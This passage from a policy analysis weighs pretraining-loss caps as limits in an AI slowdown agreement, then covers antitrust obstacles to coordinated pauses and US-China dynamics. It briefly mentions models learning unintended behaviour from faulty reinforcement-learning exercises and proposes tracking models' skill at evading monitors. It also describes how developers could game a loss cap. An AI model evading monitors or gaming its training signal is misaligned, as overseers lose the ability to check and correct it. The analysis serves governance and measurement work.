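Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious faults as a limit, mainly that it doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. The table uses figures from Kaplan's article, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, with a hypothetical minimum loss of 0.89. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

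| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Forbidden |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. OpenAI had improved o1 and o3 mostly through reinforcement learning, which barely changes the loss.

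Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by altering their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

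*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of such gaming. A developer could build a model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign every Z a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one, so auditors would need to read the training code and data. Companies can improve their scores on ordinary AI tests by training on the questions, whereas under a loss limit, training on the test text would only make a company look closer to the limit.

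Kaplan has shown that loss should not be the only limit, but Pachocki had already proposed using it with other measurements. A cap on loss could still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity and found that their capability scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for closed models, a perplexity cap could cut the pace of progress by at most about half, and probably by less, since companies would move staff and computing power to whatever the cap allowed.

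Kaplan would also track a model's capabilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual dangers but would be harder for diplomats to write into an agreement. Companies can choose or train for the tests behind the capability score, and a laboratory would have to estimate how much its models had sped up its own researchers. Loss is easier to state as a number, but Anthropic and OpenAI have measured it on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily make a shared test, and they support the cap despite its faults.

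Kaplan's article also gives a reason for care in drafting limits on computing power. According to 凤凰网, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. A treaty that borrowed the 10²⁶ threshold from California's SB 1047 would have missed most of them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR who prefers perplexity to computing power for a similar reason, since much recent progress has come from using chips more efficiently.

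### Why competitors may not simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as one of the clearest violations, because customers end up with less choice and higher prices. A company may postpone a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to postpone their models, they could face a lawsuit even if both thought the delay was necessary for safety.

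The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful, and that an industry should take such an argument to Congress.

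There is also a precedent for challenging an agreement to slow a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing equipment to reduce smog, and the companies settled without admitting this. The carmakers were accused of delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI companies would be delaying a possible danger, but a judge might not want to decide which kind of delay was good for the public.

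Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September 2026, alleging that public support for slowing AI from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers face two large obstacles. They have to show that there was an agreement, not merely that several executives said similar things. Companies are also generally free to lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and Pachocki, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026), which looks much more like lobbying than a secret deal.

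The case is unlikely to settle the law soon. Defendants in American federal cases usually have 21 or 60 days to respond, and often ask the judge to dismiss the case before either side has to hand over evidence. A ruling on whether companies may coordinate for safety would probably come in 2027 at the earliest. The late November proposals could somewhat strengthen the plaintiffs' argument, because Altman and Brockman now want specific common limits and Kaplan has publicly offered to collaborate on measures.

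Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Both have a point, because they may be talking about different kinds of work. Companies can usually compare ways to test for biological risks without discussing prices or release dates, and Kaplan and Pachocki have been exchanging loss figures in public. But a joint promise not to train below a loss of 0.70 would restrict what companies make, so their lawyers would have good reason to worry about antitrust risk.

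Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker and can separate harmless exchanges from dangerous ones, while an exemption might shelter a cartel that used safety as an excuse. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used guidance to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks. But guidance does not stop customers from suing for three times their losses, so it would give companies little reassurance about agreeing to a binding limit on training.

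The antitrust defence that Congress gave American oil companies in 1975 is a better model. After the oil embargo of 1973–74, the United States and its allies agreed to share oil in an emergency, but private companies had the tankers and most of the information. Congress therefore protected companies for actions that carried out the governments' programme, and let the Justice Department and the FTC monitor their meetings. An AI law could similarly protect companies that carry out an agreement with China, as long as officials attend their meetings and the companies do not discuss prices or customers. The president can also approve some voluntary agreements between companies under the Defense Production Act, though nobody has tested whether that power would cover an AI slowdown.

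Any direct deal with Chinese companies would also have to comply with Chinese law. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or restrict new technology, with exceptions for some public purposes. American export controls could also obstruct a deal, since the United States put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, eight months after the company signed in Seoul.

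### Would companies across the Pacific gain by staying out?

If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the Chinese companies would catch up. Goldstein thinks Beijing is unlikely to join a pause and is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American advantage. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the capabilities of today's best models and become widely available.

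How much outsiders gain depends on how long the pause lasts. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep moving at the same speed, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a quarter of its lead, while an eleven-day pause like OpenAI's in September would use up about 6%. A limit with no end date could eventually use up the whole lead.

Outsiders may gain less than this arithmetic implies, because some of them learn from the leaders. If Chinese companies distill American models on the scale Anthropic alleges, they will have less to copy when American progress slows. Anthropic also meant to use part of its delay to protect its weights from theft. But a limit on training does not stop researchers from finding better methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused discoveries could leak to competitors, or let a company that broke the agreement leap ahead. They would also limit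 research on pretraining methods, but compliance would be much harder to check.

Chinese companies can join private agreements, as Zhipu did in Seoul, but American companies have little power to make them comply. Alibaba would lose few customers if OpenAI accused it of breaking a promise. The Chinese government can punish Alibaba, but only if it learns of the breach. A short pause to fix a security problem can therefore work among American companies alone, but a lasting limit needs the Chinese government's support.

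### What diplomats should borrow and what they should decide themselves

Companies can try out a rule much faster than governments can negotiate one. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework became law in California in less than two years. Once someone outside OpenAI has tested its figure of 35 seconds, officials could use it to help decide how quickly companies should have to stop a dangerous job. Even a failed proposal can help, since negotiators have learned from the argument over perplexity what a limit on pretraining would miss.

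No one has shown that companies have tested a limit on capability, or that a developer would obey one when a competitor was about to exceed it. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment partly because it expected competitors not to stop. A diplomat can borrow a reporting form or a test procedure with some confidence, but should treat a proposed loss limit of 0.70 as a starting point for negotiation.

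Choosing a limit on AI is also a political decision, because a low limit might delay a cure for a disease and a high one might expose people to an attack they never agreed to risk. Companies that set the limit by private agreement would be making that choice for patients and for countries without a laboratory of their own, and they might set it to suit their next product. Two companies can already shape what the public learns about a dangerous discovery, as their joint statement on cryptography shows, though in that case they consulted the government.

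Some of the companies' leaders want governments to take over. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that in September Pachocki called for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that he and Altman have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development. Such appeals require little of the companies while no government acts on them, and OpenAI has continued to release models.

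A government could accept the offer by asking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to run the same loss test on the same secret text, with government testers present. It could invite Alibaba and Z.ai to do the same in China with Chinese testers. The results would show both governments whether they could measure the same thing before they promised to restrict it, but would not show where to set the limit.
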